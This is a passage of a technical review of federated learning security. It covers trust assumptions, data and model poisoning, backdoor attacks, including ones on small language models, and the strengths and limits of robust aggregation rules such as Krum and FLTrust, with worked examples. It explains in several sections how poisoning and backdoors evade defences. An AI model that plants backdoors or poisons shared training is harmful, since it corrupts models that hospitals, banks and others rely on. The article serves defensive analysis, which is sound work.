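# Federated learning in health, finance and defence: threats, assurance and standards

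## What is federated learning, and what is taken on trust?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A coordinating server combines these changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from people's photos and typed messages without copying them to a data centre. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses, including next-word prediction on Android phones, speech recognition at Apple, and models that learn from several hospitals'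 medical records or several banks' fraud data.

Each party that trains in such a scheme is a participant (papers usually write "client"), and the change it sends is its update. The scheme is attractive because the raw data never moves, but this also means that nobody, including the server's operator, sees all the data that shaped the model.

### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks into five steps. The server selects participants, then sends them the current model and a training program. Each participant runs the program on its own data. The server collects and combines the updates, then applies the result to the shared model. Training a model for phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

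The formula by which the server combines updates is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, which was still the most widely used rule when Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, surveyed the field:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are the shared model's parameters at the start and end of round $t$. Each participant $k$, of the $K$ in the round, holds $n_k$ training examples and trains from $w_t$ to reach parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The total number of examples across all $K$ participants is $n$. Because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, the server gets the same result by adding the weighted average of the updates $w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ to $w_t$.

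Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and one model parameter starts the round at 2.0. Local training moves it to 3.0 at the first hospital, 2.4 at the second and 1.8 at the third. The server weights each value by the hospital's share of the records, so the new shared value is (0.1 × 3.0) + (0.3 × 2.4) + (0.6 × 1.8) = 2.10. This is lower than the plain average of 2.4 because the largest hospital has the lowest value. The server repeats the calculation for every parameter, and even a small image model in the 2016 experiments had 1,663,370 parameters.

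Participants take many training steps between exchanges to reduce communication. If each makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of $B$ examples, participant $k$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps per round. With five passes and batches of 50, the smallest hospital takes 100 steps and the largest takes 600. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a method that averages after every step.

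Every round of federated learning begins with the server sending out one common model, because averaging networks that started from different points can work badly. In one experiment, averaging the parameters of two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting points gave a bad result. When both networks started from the same point, the average did better than either of them, even though each had learned from its own 600 examples.

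### Phones and institutions, rows and columns

Federations come in two sizes, with different working conditions. The figures below are the typical ones that Avent and colleagues give.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Phones, sensors and other devices | Organisations, or one company's data centres in different regions |
| How many | Up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Who joins a round | A sample of 50 to 5,000 | Usually everyone |
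| Identity | The server keeps no identifiers; most devices take part once | The server knows each participant by name |
| Reliability | 5% or more drop out of a round | Few drop out |

*Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) likewise puts the usual maximum number of participating organisations at about a hundred. The number of participants matters for trust because one phone among a thousand contributes about a thousandth of the average, while one hospital among three may contribute more than half. The server's operator can, though, contact the hospital directly.

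The other distinction is how the data is divided. In a horizontal split, participants hold the same kinds of fields about different people, as two hospitals with similar scans do. In a vertical split, they hold different fields about the same people. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bank and a retailer in one city, which share many customers but hold different information about them. Federated averaging suits the horizontal case. In vertical training, the parties exchange intermediate results of the calculation, and there may be no central server. The finished model also stays divided, so the parties must cooperate for each prediction. Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, call this a "double black box" because neither the partial outputs nor their combination is transparent to a human overseer. They know of no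 research that addresses the problem.

Most projects in health, finance and defence are cross-silo because institutions hold the data and cannot share it. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 practitioners for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* and found that current cross-silo applications are mostly in healthcare and finance, where data protection laws such as Europe's GDPR and America's HIPAA drive interest in the approach. The study has no defence category, but the same reasoning applies, because armed services and allied ministries are few, know one another, and cannot pool classified material. Each sector has exceptions. Medical research on patients' own phones is cross-device, and a fleet of drones would also be closer to cross-device than to cross-silo.

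### What each party takes on trust

The 2016 paper understates how much is taken on trust when it concedes that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". A federation in its basic form rests on at least five assumptions.

1. *The participants' data is what they say it is.* The server and the other participants assume that the records are real, the labels right and the count $n_k$ honest. If the smallest hospital in the example claimed 10,000 records in place of 1,000, the shared value would come out at 2.53, and nothing in the formula would expose the false count. Free riders, participants that contribute no data and collect the finished model anyway, exploit the same blind spot. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data.

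2. *The participants run the training program they receive.* A participant controls its own machines and can return any numbers it likes. Model poisoning means corrupting the update itself. Either kind of poisoning can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a chosen trigger. A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything at all, through malice or fault, and robust aggregation is any aggregation rule designed to limit the damage from bad updates.

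3. *The server does its sums correctly.* Participants receive a new model each round and have no means of checking how the server arrived at it. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) points out that banks and hospitals often hire a third party to run the server, and that this party could leave out someone's update unnoticed. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle settle the matter: it shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. So could a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can report which code it runs; the report is called remote attestation. Neither is routine. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, still describe efficient public checking as limited for aggregation rules that discard outliers.

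4. *The software has no serious bugs.* Everyone depends on this, and remote debugging is hard because developers rarely get full access to another institution's systems. Two of the healthcare interviewees told Kuo and colleagues that they worried about results from other sites even when no error had appeared.

5. *Updates do not give the data away.* They can. If a model's inputs are simple word counts, McMahan and colleagues noted, the non-zero entries in an update may list exactly the words a user typed. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write in their introductory material that updates "do not reflect private or personal information", which is wrong as it stands and sits oddly in a survey that goes on to catalogue leaks. Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from an update. Two defences recur: secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the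 sum of the updates, and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one participant, can change the output.

Working federations mostly rely on contracts to cover these assumptions. All 21 interviewees described projects run under legal contracts between organisations with an established relationship, and every deployment had a single trusted coordinator. The contracts set out the training protocol, the data each party should contribute, and penalties for violation. They don't prevent attacks, but they give the injured party grounds to sue. One platform provider said that its collaborations did not require privacy-enhancing technology. That may be a reasonable judgement among a handful of teaching hospitals. However, about half of the interviewees worked on projects in production, and interviews can establish what people rely on but not how often they are let down.

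### The checks that local data removes

Someone training a model on centrally held data has to assume less, because she can inspect the data. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) lists six things that model builders ordinarily do by inspecting data. Model builders read a few random examples to check that the values make sense. They look at the cases the model gets wrong, at words or labels it does not recognise, and at records from groups on which it performs badly. They have people label examples by hand, and they look for kinds of record that appear in use but were scarce in training. A federated model builder sees only aggregated outputs, such as metrics and parameters, and can do none of this directly.

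The loss is less complete in a cross-silo federation, where each hospital's staff can still read their own records but can't compare them with those at other sites. A scan labelled by one hospital's convention looks normal there, and the conflict shows only when it is placed next to another hospital's scan. Even agreeing on field names takes effort. A finance interviewee in the study by Kuo and colleagues gave the example of one party's "address" being another's "location". An institution may also need separate approval before it can release even a sample for comparison.

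Testing the updates from outside is a partial substitute. The server can keep its own test set or ask participants to score one another's models, but according to *FedDebug* (2023), it then depends on the test data or on what the participants report. Institutions often want to see the federated model match one trained on pooled data, but the rules that led them to federate usually forbid them to train the pooled model.

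### Dependability and credibility

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", and trust as "accepted dependence". A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service departs from what it should be. Many errors never lead to a failure. For example, a mislabelled batch of scans is a fault, the distorted parameters are an error, and a missed tumour is a failure.

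Their definition combines two properties, and federated learning can have one without the other. Dependability here means that training delivers a correct model despite faults and attacks. Credibility means that outsiders have checkable grounds for believing claims about the training. A claim of dependability needs a threat model, a statement of who may attack, what they know, what they can do and what they want. Credibility needs an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety or security claim to its evidence.

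Google's earlier system for training its Android keyboard shows how a run can be sound and still lack credibility. Phones computed updates, and cryptography and added noise limited what the server could learn. Daly and colleagues write that a phone's owner could, with substantial effort, inspect the program on the phone. The owner could not verify what ran on the server, so even if Google did everything it said, an outsider had only its word for it. In the replacement that Google described in September 2026, phones upload encrypted training data to trusted hardware, and a public log lists the programs that may process it. Raw data now leaves the phone in encrypted form, which the 2016 definition ruled out. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) had already proposed defining the field by privacy principles instead of by where the computation happens.

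A public log shows which program ran, but not whether the program worked correctly. Augenstein and colleagues simulated a bug using posts from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The text-processing step joins the first two words of some sentences, so that "Good day" becomes a single unknown word. Even if every participant used the approved code, every round left a signed record, and an auditor confirmed the server's arithmetic, the model would still learn from mangled sentences, because the bug is in the approved code.

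A model builder who tracked the rate of unknown words would see it jump but could not read the sentences to find out why. The researchers therefore trained a second model, under differential privacy, to generate typical unknown words. Without the bug, its list began with "regex" and "jsfiddle"; with the bug at a 10% rate, "i have" and "i am" came first, which revealed the problem. The researchers chose bugs that even crude synthetic examples would reveal, and they say that other kinds would need much more faithful examples.

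## How can one participant spoil the shared model?

A single participant can spoil the shared model by accident. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size train a model that predicts a risk score by multiplying a patient's blood glucose by one learned weight. Nine record glucose in millimoles per litre, and the tenth uses milligrams per decilitre, which makes the same reading about 18 times larger. If the patients are alike and the weight starts at zero, the first training step changes the weight by some amount s at each of the nine hospitals and by about 18s at the tenth, because the change is proportional to the input. The average change is about 2.7s, and two thirds of it comes from the tenth hospital.

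Further rounds make matters worse. If the nine hospitals trained without the tenth, they would reach a weight of 1. The tenth, training alone, would reach 1/18, or about 0.056, because its readings are larger. If training minimises squared error and the server averages after every step, the shared weight ends at 27/333, or about 0.08. One hospital in ten has pulled the weight almost all the way to the value that suits its own units, and the model now nearly ignores glucose at the other nine.

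Wrong labels can do similar harm. A site that codes diseased patients as 0 and healthy ones as 1, when every other site does the opposite, trains the model backwards. A broken preprocessing step might crop the relevant part out of every scan. Some faults don't come from the records themselves. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists stalled processes and unrepresentative samples among the practical causes of Byzantine behaviour. The server receives only the resulting update, which doesn't show whether malice or carelessness produced it.

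### Poisoned data, poisoned updates and backdoors

Data poisoning is often such a fault committed on purpose. In label flipping, its simplest form, the attacker replaces the true labels with false ones. If there are only two classes, the attacker swaps the labels and sends the same update that the hospital with reversed codes would send in good faith.

An attacker can spoil the shared model through false data without controlling a participant. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that hospitals and banks collect their records from patients and customers, some of whom may supply false data. This method takes little effort, but the attacker can obtain only updates that some set of records would produce, because the participant's own software still computes the update. The paper gives the example of a function that returns the larger of its two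 inputs. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data will make it 5.

In model poisoning, the attacker controls a participant's machine and can write a value such as 5 directly into its update. The attacker also receives the current model whenever the server selects that machine, and can adapt the next update to the last result. A data poisoner usually prepares the records once, before training starts, and never sees the model.

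Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all kinds of input, and a modest one may go unnoticed for a long time because the operator has no unattacked model for comparison. If an attack holds a model at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, the operator may conclude that 80% is the best achievable.

A backdoor attack does not change the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The trigger may be artificial, such as a small letter F stamped on an image, or natural, such as stripes behind a car. A standard test set will not reveal the backdoor unless some examples happen to contain the trigger. Testing is therefore a weak check, even in a consortium that can agree on a common test set.

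### Why the average gives way

Plain averaging has no defence against a participant that sends arbitrary numbers. Let $n$ participants with equal weights send updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$, whose average is $\bar{u}$. If one of them adds $n d$ to its update, where $d$ is any shift it likes, the server computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i + n d\right) = \bar{u} + d .$$

The attacker has moved the average by exactly $d$. To do this, he must add $d$ multiplied by the number of participants, so in a federation of a thousand he adds a thousand times $d$. A larger number is no harder to send, so a large federation is no safer than a small one once he is in the round.

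The same argument applies when the weights differ, as in federated averaging, with the participant's weight in place of $1/n$. In the earlier example of three hospitals, the smallest has a weight of 0.1. To raise the shared value by 3, it has to add 30 to its honest value of 3.0 and report 33.0. The largest hospital, with a weight of 0.6, would need to add only 5.

Blanchard and colleagues proved this more generally for every rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. Under any such rule, a single Byzantine participant that knows the other updates can make the server compute any vector it chooses. Without that knowledge, it can't choose the exact result, but it can still wreck the model by sending a very large random vector. The server could give that participant a weight of zero, but only after identifying it. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust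 Federated Learning* (2019) repeats the result for federated training, where one compromised device is enough.

The proof applies when a Byzantine participant is in the round and the server accepts updates of any size. Most of the disagreement over how dangerous poisoning is in practice is about whether these two conditions hold.

### The sceptical case

By 2021 researchers had published many attacks, but Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, thought most of them assumed an unrealistically powerful attacker. In leading papers, the attacker controls up to a quarter of all participants. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter would be 250 million phones. Buying that many would cost over $6 billion at $25 each, the price Shejwalkar and colleagues quote for cheap hardware. They add that anyone who controlled so many phones could make money more easily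 by stealing logins.

The proposed limits on the share of participants an attacker could compromise are much lower for cross-device federations: at most 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which is harder because the attacker must break into each device. In a federation of a billion phones, that would still be a million devices for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning. These figures are informed guesses based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not measurements of actual compromise.

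Within the limits, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks on three datasets of handwritten characters, small photographs and shopping records. Data poisoning under plain averaging reduced accuracy by 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1 percentage points respectively. Model poisoning reduced it by 10.0, 3.7 and 9.0 points according to the paper's introduction, but in its results section the loss on handwritten characters is about 2 points for model poisoning and about 5 for data poisoning. With a simple cap on the size of each update, the loss stayed below one point for all three datasets, even with 1% of participants compromised. They concluded that federated learning on phones is highly robust in practice, and that a cap that needs little computation protects it about as well as elaborate rules do.

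The conclusion is better supported for the cap than for plain averaging. The paper states that under plain averaging, model poisoning stops all further learning as soon as the server selects one compromised participant. The reported accuracy can still be high because it is the best that the model reached in any round. If a run trained well for 300 rounds and then collapsed, its reported accuracy would be its peak. An operator could rescue such a run by restoring an earlier copy of the model, but only if she noticed the collapse and knew when it began.

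Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness to sampling, because the server picks so few devices each round that most rounds contain no attacker. How much this helps depends on the sample size and the length of training. If 0.01% of devices in a very large population are compromised and the server samples 50 per round, it picks an attacker about once in 200 rounds. The chance of completing even a short run of 500 rounds without one is about 8%. If the server samples 5,000 devices per round, about 39% of rounds contain at least one attacker. Sampling delays the first bad update, but another defence has to limit the damage from it.

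### A broader test in 2026

Chen, Zhao and colleagues took up the sceptical case with more kinds of data in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (March 2026). They built a test system called TFLlib and simulated 100 participants, with the server randomly selecting 10 per round. Between 1% and 10% of participants were malicious, and the server used federated averaging with no defence against poisoning. These percentages are 10 to 1,000 times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues had called practical, although both settings are presented as realistic.

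| Dataset | Content | Model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 60,000 small colour photographs in 10 classes | Image network (ResNet18) | 2,000 |
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters, divided by writer | Image network (ResNet18) | 2,000 |
| AGNews | News articles on four topics | Small language model (TinyBERT) | 500 |
| IMDB | Film reviews, positive or negative | Small language model (TinyBERT) | 500 |
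| Texas100 | 67,330 hospital discharge records, 100 procedures | Simple neural network | 500 |
| Purchase100 | 197,324 shopping histories | Simple neural network | 500 |

Chen and colleagues compared an ideal setting with a practical one. In the ideal setting, participants hold similar data, train for the same amount of time and never lose their connection. In the practical setting, the data is unevenly divided, slower devices train less, and some updates never reach the server.

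Four of the six backdoor attacks in TFLlib run on all three types of data. Model replacement enlarges the malicious update so that it dominates the average. The distributed backdoor attack splits one trigger into pieces and gives each malicious participant a piece. EdgeCase uses inputs that rarely appear in ordinary training data, and Neurotoxin places the backdoor in parts of the network that later training changes little. Chen and colleagues tested the other two attacks, CerP and A3FL, only on images.

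Most earlier studies reported how often the backdoor worked after the final round. Chen and colleagues averaged the success rate over the last tenth of training (200 rounds for images and 50 for the rest) and also measured how much it fluctuated. They tracked accuracy on ordinary inputs in the same way, because an attack that ruins normal performance is easy to notice. They defined matching measures of lost accuracy for untargeted attacks, but the preprint gives results only for backdoors. It plots these results as curves, with no table of success rates, so they allow comparisons but don't provide exact figures.

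In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, results varied by attack and dataset. On the hospital records, EdgeCase stayed consistently effective, while the other three attacks did much worse at every proportion of attackers. On the shopping histories, the distributed attack often succeeded at one proportion of attackers, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that proportion. Adding attackers did not reliably make the attacks more successful. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, news articles and film reviews, and the strongest ones on the two text datasets barely reduced ordinary accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the literature overstates the risk but that backdoors "remain a real threat".

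Two features of the design weaken the reassuring half of that conclusion. First, Chen and colleagues bar attackers from enlarging their updates in the practical setting, arguing that this visibly harms accuracy. Model replacement depends on enlarging updates, so it may have performed poorly because of this restriction. Second, they credit random sampling with weakening the attacks. However, the published configuration applies random selection to every attack, and the ideal and practical settings differ in how uneven the participants are. If the experiments ran this way, the gap between the settings reflects the effect of unevenness and cannot show how much protection sampling gave.

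Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. Only IBM FL, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower list a robust aggregation rule, and all three include Krum. The other 11 list no defence against poisoning. All 14 offer federated averaging and at least one privacy technique, so the developers have put much more work into keeping participants' data secret than into limiting what a participant can do to the model. An institution that installs one of these platforms with its default settings may well be running federated averaging, whose result a single bad update can overturn.

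### Checking the sampling argument

Chen and colleagues use an example to show how much sampling restricts an attacker. The server picks 10 of 100 devices per round, and an attack needs at least four malicious devices among those 10. They write that the attacker must compromise at least 71 of the 100 devices to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round.

The correct figure is 69. If $M$ devices are compromised and $X$ of them are in the sample,

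$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{3} \frac{\binom{M}{j}\binom{100-M}{10-j}}{\binom{100}{10}} .$$

This gives 98.9% for $M = 68$ and 99.1% for $M = 69$. The answer 71 comes from treating the ten picks as independent, as though the server could choose the same device twice in one round. The error is small and does not affect their point.

The requirement that a round almost certainly include four attackers matters more. Some coordinated attacks may need that many, but one attacker is enough to overturn a plain average. With 10 of the 100 devices compromised, 67% of rounds contain at least one attacker. About 0.8% of rounds, or roughly 16 in 2,000, contain four or more, so an attacker who can wait does not need 99% certainty about any particular round.

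A second example has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular device in five particular rounds. If ten devices are compromised, the chance that the server picks at least one of them in each of those rounds is about 13%.

### When everyone joins every round

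The reassuring results in both studies come from federations of phones. In a cross-silo federation, every participant normally joins every round, so sampling gives no protection. A malicious hospital would take part in all 500 rounds, compared with about 50 for one malicious device in the 100-device example.

The low percentages don't apply to small federations of hospitals either. The smallest possible compromise is one hospital, which is 5% of the participants in a federation of 20 and 33% in a federation of three, so a limit of 0.01% is meaningless at that size.

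Shejwalkar and colleagues considered cross-silo federations separately and found data poisoning completely ineffective in them, even against plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning because they considered it impractical. They reasoned that contracts bind the participants, professionals maintain the software, and an organisation that cheated would risk a lawsuit or prosecution. An outside attacker would have to break into a hospital or bank and remain inside throughout training, which is harder than stealing a database and leaving.

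This is a sensible argument about how often such attacks will happen, but it offers no evidence about how much damage one would do. It also covers only deliberate attacks. A contract doesn't stop a laboratory from exporting glucose readings in the wrong units, and well-maintained software will train on them without flagging the error.

### An attack without coordination

Another reason for scepticism was that most strong attacks require the malicious participants to exchange information in every round so that their updates support one another. This takes a command network that security staff may detect, and one broken link can stop the attack.

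In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) removed that requirement. Each compromised participant in their attack works alone, using only its own data and the shared models the server sends to everyone. It does not know what the other participants send or which aggregation rule the server uses. The researchers tested the attack on six datasets, mostly in simulated cross-silo federations, with 20% of participants malicious. They measured accuracy over the last tenth of training, so a late collapse lowers the measured accuracy.

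Under plain averaging, the stronger of two versions of the attack cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 95% to about 14%. On the CIFAR10 photographs, in a federation of 50 participants, accuracy fell from 87% to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Several published defences did little better on the digits, losing around 80 points. A rule related to Krum limited the losses to between 10 and 22 points across the eight test set-ups. The attack defeated five defences on the digits even when only 5% of participants were malicious.

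The FLTrust defence held up best, losing fewer than nine points in every set-up. The server keeps a small trusted dataset and compares each incoming update with one it computes from that data. Mouri and colleagues object that a server holding data breaks a founding principle of federated learning, yet they recommend FLTrust wherever someone can collect such data. The data has to be representative. On shopping records, accuracy fell from 74% to 62% as the mix of classes in the trusted set became more skewed.

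Sampling participants did not protect a simulated phone-like federation. The server picked 500 of the 50,000 participants each round, and accuracy under plain averaging fell from 71% to 10%. If 20% of participants are malicious, a round of that size includes about 100 attackers.

The results of Mouri and colleagues are compatible with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, although Mouri and colleagues say they disagree with the earlier study. The earlier study allowed 0.01% of devices to send poisoned updates, and the later one allowed 20%, a share 2,000 times as high. Mouri and colleagues defend the higher figure by citing malware that has infected phones on a large scale, but nobody has reported malware that tampers with federated training. Their list of defences also omits the simple size cap on its own, which was the earlier study's main practical recommendation.

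Mouri and colleagues' attack does not require malicious institutions to coordinate, but the attacker must still gain access to them. The paper calls it extremely difficult to breach several secure organisations, and controlling 20% of a 50-member federation would mean breaching ten. A compromised software update, which the paper lists as a possible route, could make separate breaches unnecessary. Hospitals in one federation typically run the same training software, so a single corrupted release could reach all of them at once, and the malicious copies would not need to communicate.

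## How well do robust aggregation rules work?

A robust aggregation rule would have protected the other nine hospitals from the one that recorded glucose in different units. Those nine changed the weight by s in the first step, but the tenth raised the average change to 2.7s. The median change is s, so a server that used the median would have trained as if the tenth hospital had not taken part.

That helps when the tenth hospital has made a mistake. But a hospital with unusual patients also sends unusual updates, and most robust rules treat those updates the same way as mistaken ones.

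### Five rules, step by step

Suppose $n$ participants send updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$, each a list of $d$ numbers, one per model parameter. The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately: the server sorts the $n$ values and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, the server sorts them too, drops a fraction $\beta$ from each end and averages the rest:

$$\text{trim}_\beta(u)_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{i \in U_j} u_{i,j}$$

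Here $U_j$ is the set of participants whose values for parameter $j$ survive the trimming. Statisticians have long used both formulas to limit the effect of outliers. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved how accurate these formulas are in distributed training.

Suppose five participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −6 for one parameter. The mean is −0.4, so a single participant has reversed the direction of the step. The median is 1.0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the trimmed mean drops −6 and 1.1 and averages the other three values, giving 0.97.

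Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Blanchard and colleagues first considered a simpler rule, adopting the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers working together can defeat this simpler rule. If five honest participants send 1, one attacker sends 61 and the other sends 11, the average of all seven is 11. Total squared distance is smallest at the average, so the server adopts the second attacker's update.

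Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. The operator chooses $f$, the number of bad participants to allow for, and the server scores each update by its distances to its nearest neighbours only:

$$s(i) = \sum_{k \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_k \rVert^2$$

$N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $u_i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score. With seven participants and $f = 2$, each update has three neighbours, the honest updates score 0, and Krum returns 1. In the five-participant example with $f = 1$, an update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and an update of −6 scores about 97. Multi-Krum, a variant, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

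Norm clipping keeps every update but shrinks any that is longer than a cap $M$:

$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert u_i \rVert / M)}$$

This is the size cap that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommended for phones. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) had already reported that the cap considerably limited the backdoor attacks known at the time. With a cap of 1.5, the −6 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.5, so the attacker has halved the step but can't reverse it.

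*FLTrust* (2020), the defence that held up best against Mouri and colleagues' attack, compares each update with the server's own update $u_0$, computed from a small trusted dataset. Each participant gets a trust score $S_i$ that depends on how closely the two updates agree in direction:

$$S_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{u_i \cdot u_0}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_0 \rVert}\right), \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{1}{\sum_i S_i} \sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i\, \frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\, u_i$$

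Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). A participant's update of (2, 0) points the same way and scores 1, while (3, 4) scores 0.6 and (−6, 0) scores 0. The server rescales the two updates with nonzero scores to length 1, which gives (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average, weighted by score, is (0.85, 0.30). An attacker gains nothing by sending a larger update, because only its direction counts.

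### When the outlier is honest

If the −6 were instead 3.0, from a children's hospital that had trained correctly on its own patients, all five values would be genuine, so the right answer would be their plain average, 1.4.

| Rule | Fifth value is −6 (attack) | Fifth value is 3.0 (honest) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped from each end | 0.97 | 1.03 |
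| Krum, $f = 1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Norm clipping, cap 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| FLTrust, server's own update 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The trimmed mean discards the 3.0 exactly as it discarded the −6. The median and Krum also give the same answer in both cases. Clipping keeps part of the children's hospital's contribution, but it keeps part of the attack as well. Raising the cap to 3 would let the honest 3.0 through in full and would let the attacker pull the average down to 0.2. (With only one parameter, FLTrust simply returns the server's own value, which is why it shows 1.0 twice.)

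The damage can be worse when several honest participants share the unusual feature. For example, three hospitals in ten might treat a rare disease, and some parameters might respond only to scans of it. Those three hospitals would send 1 for these parameters, and the other seven would send 0. The average is 0.3, but the median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops three values from each end. A server using either rule to withstand three bad hospitals would therefore discard the honest hospitals' updates to these parameters, and the model would never learn the disease. Real models rarely separate diseases this neatly, so the loss would usually be partial.

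The median, trimmed mean and Krum also treat all participants equally, whatever their size. In the earlier example of three hospitals of different sizes, weighting by records gave 2.10, while the median is 2.4. One advantage of equal treatment is that a hospital gains nothing by lying about how many records it has.

### How many bad participants a rule tolerates

Krum's proof requires $n > 2f + 2$. It also requires the true update, the one that all the honest data would give, to be long compared with the scatter of the honest updates around it. The factor by which it must be longer is

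$$\eta(n, f) = \sqrt{2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n - 2f - 2}\right)}$$

| Participants $n$ | Bad participants tolerated $f$ | Factor $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 9.1 |
| 13 | 5 | 20.6 |

The second condition gets much less attention than the first and is harder to meet. In a federation of ten with three bad participants, the true update has to be more than nine times as long as the typical error in an honest participant's update. Participants can halve this error by computing each update from four times as many records. Near the end of training, however, the true update shrinks towards zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

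*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes Krum to count one more nearby update in each score, which lets it tolerate any minority of bad participants, including one in three. The guarantee weakens as the minority grows. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that the squared error of a similarly adapted Krum is at most $6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ times the honest participants' own spread, or 12 times for one bad participant in three. Suppose two honest hospitals send 0 and 10 and an attacker sends 19. The attacker is closer to the second hospital than the first hospital is, so the rule ties between 10 and 19, though the honest average is 5. With only three participants, no formula that uses only the updates can do much when the two honest ones disagree.

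### The assumption behind the proofs

Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true update. In practice this means that every honest hospital has, in effect, a random sample of the same patients. Yin and colleagues assume the same of the records themselves. If each of $n$ participants holds $N$ records and a fraction $\alpha$ of participants is bad, they show that for a broad class of well-behaved problems the best achievable error is of the order

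$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

and that the trimmed mean achieves it, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For 20 hospitals with 10,000 records each, two of them bad, the first term is 0.001 and the second about 0.002. On these terms, protection is cheap: the attack adds less than the ordinary error from having limited data, and both terms shrink as the hospitals collect more records.

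More records don't help if hospitals treat different kinds of patients. The children's hospital would still send 3.0 with a million records, and the median would still be 1.0. The differences between honest participants also make malicious updates harder to detect. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called A Little Is Enough, in which the attackers measure how widely honest updates vary and shift their own by a small fraction of that variation. In a federation of 50 with ten attackers, the shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. About 16 of the 40 honest updates already lie beyond that point. Together with the attackers' ten, they make a majority of 26, so the median lands at or beyond the attackers' value. The shift grows as the honest data varies more, and the attackers can repeat it in the same direction every round.

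Another attack in the same survey, inner product manipulation, exploits the fact that many of the proofs bound only the distance between the rule's output and the honest average, not the output's direction. When the honest average is short and the bound is loose, the output can satisfy the bound and still point backwards, so that training makes the model worse.

### Fifty papers and their tests

Experiments could show that the rules work even when a proof's assumption is unrealistic. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments in 50 leading papers on defences and found six recurring weaknesses.

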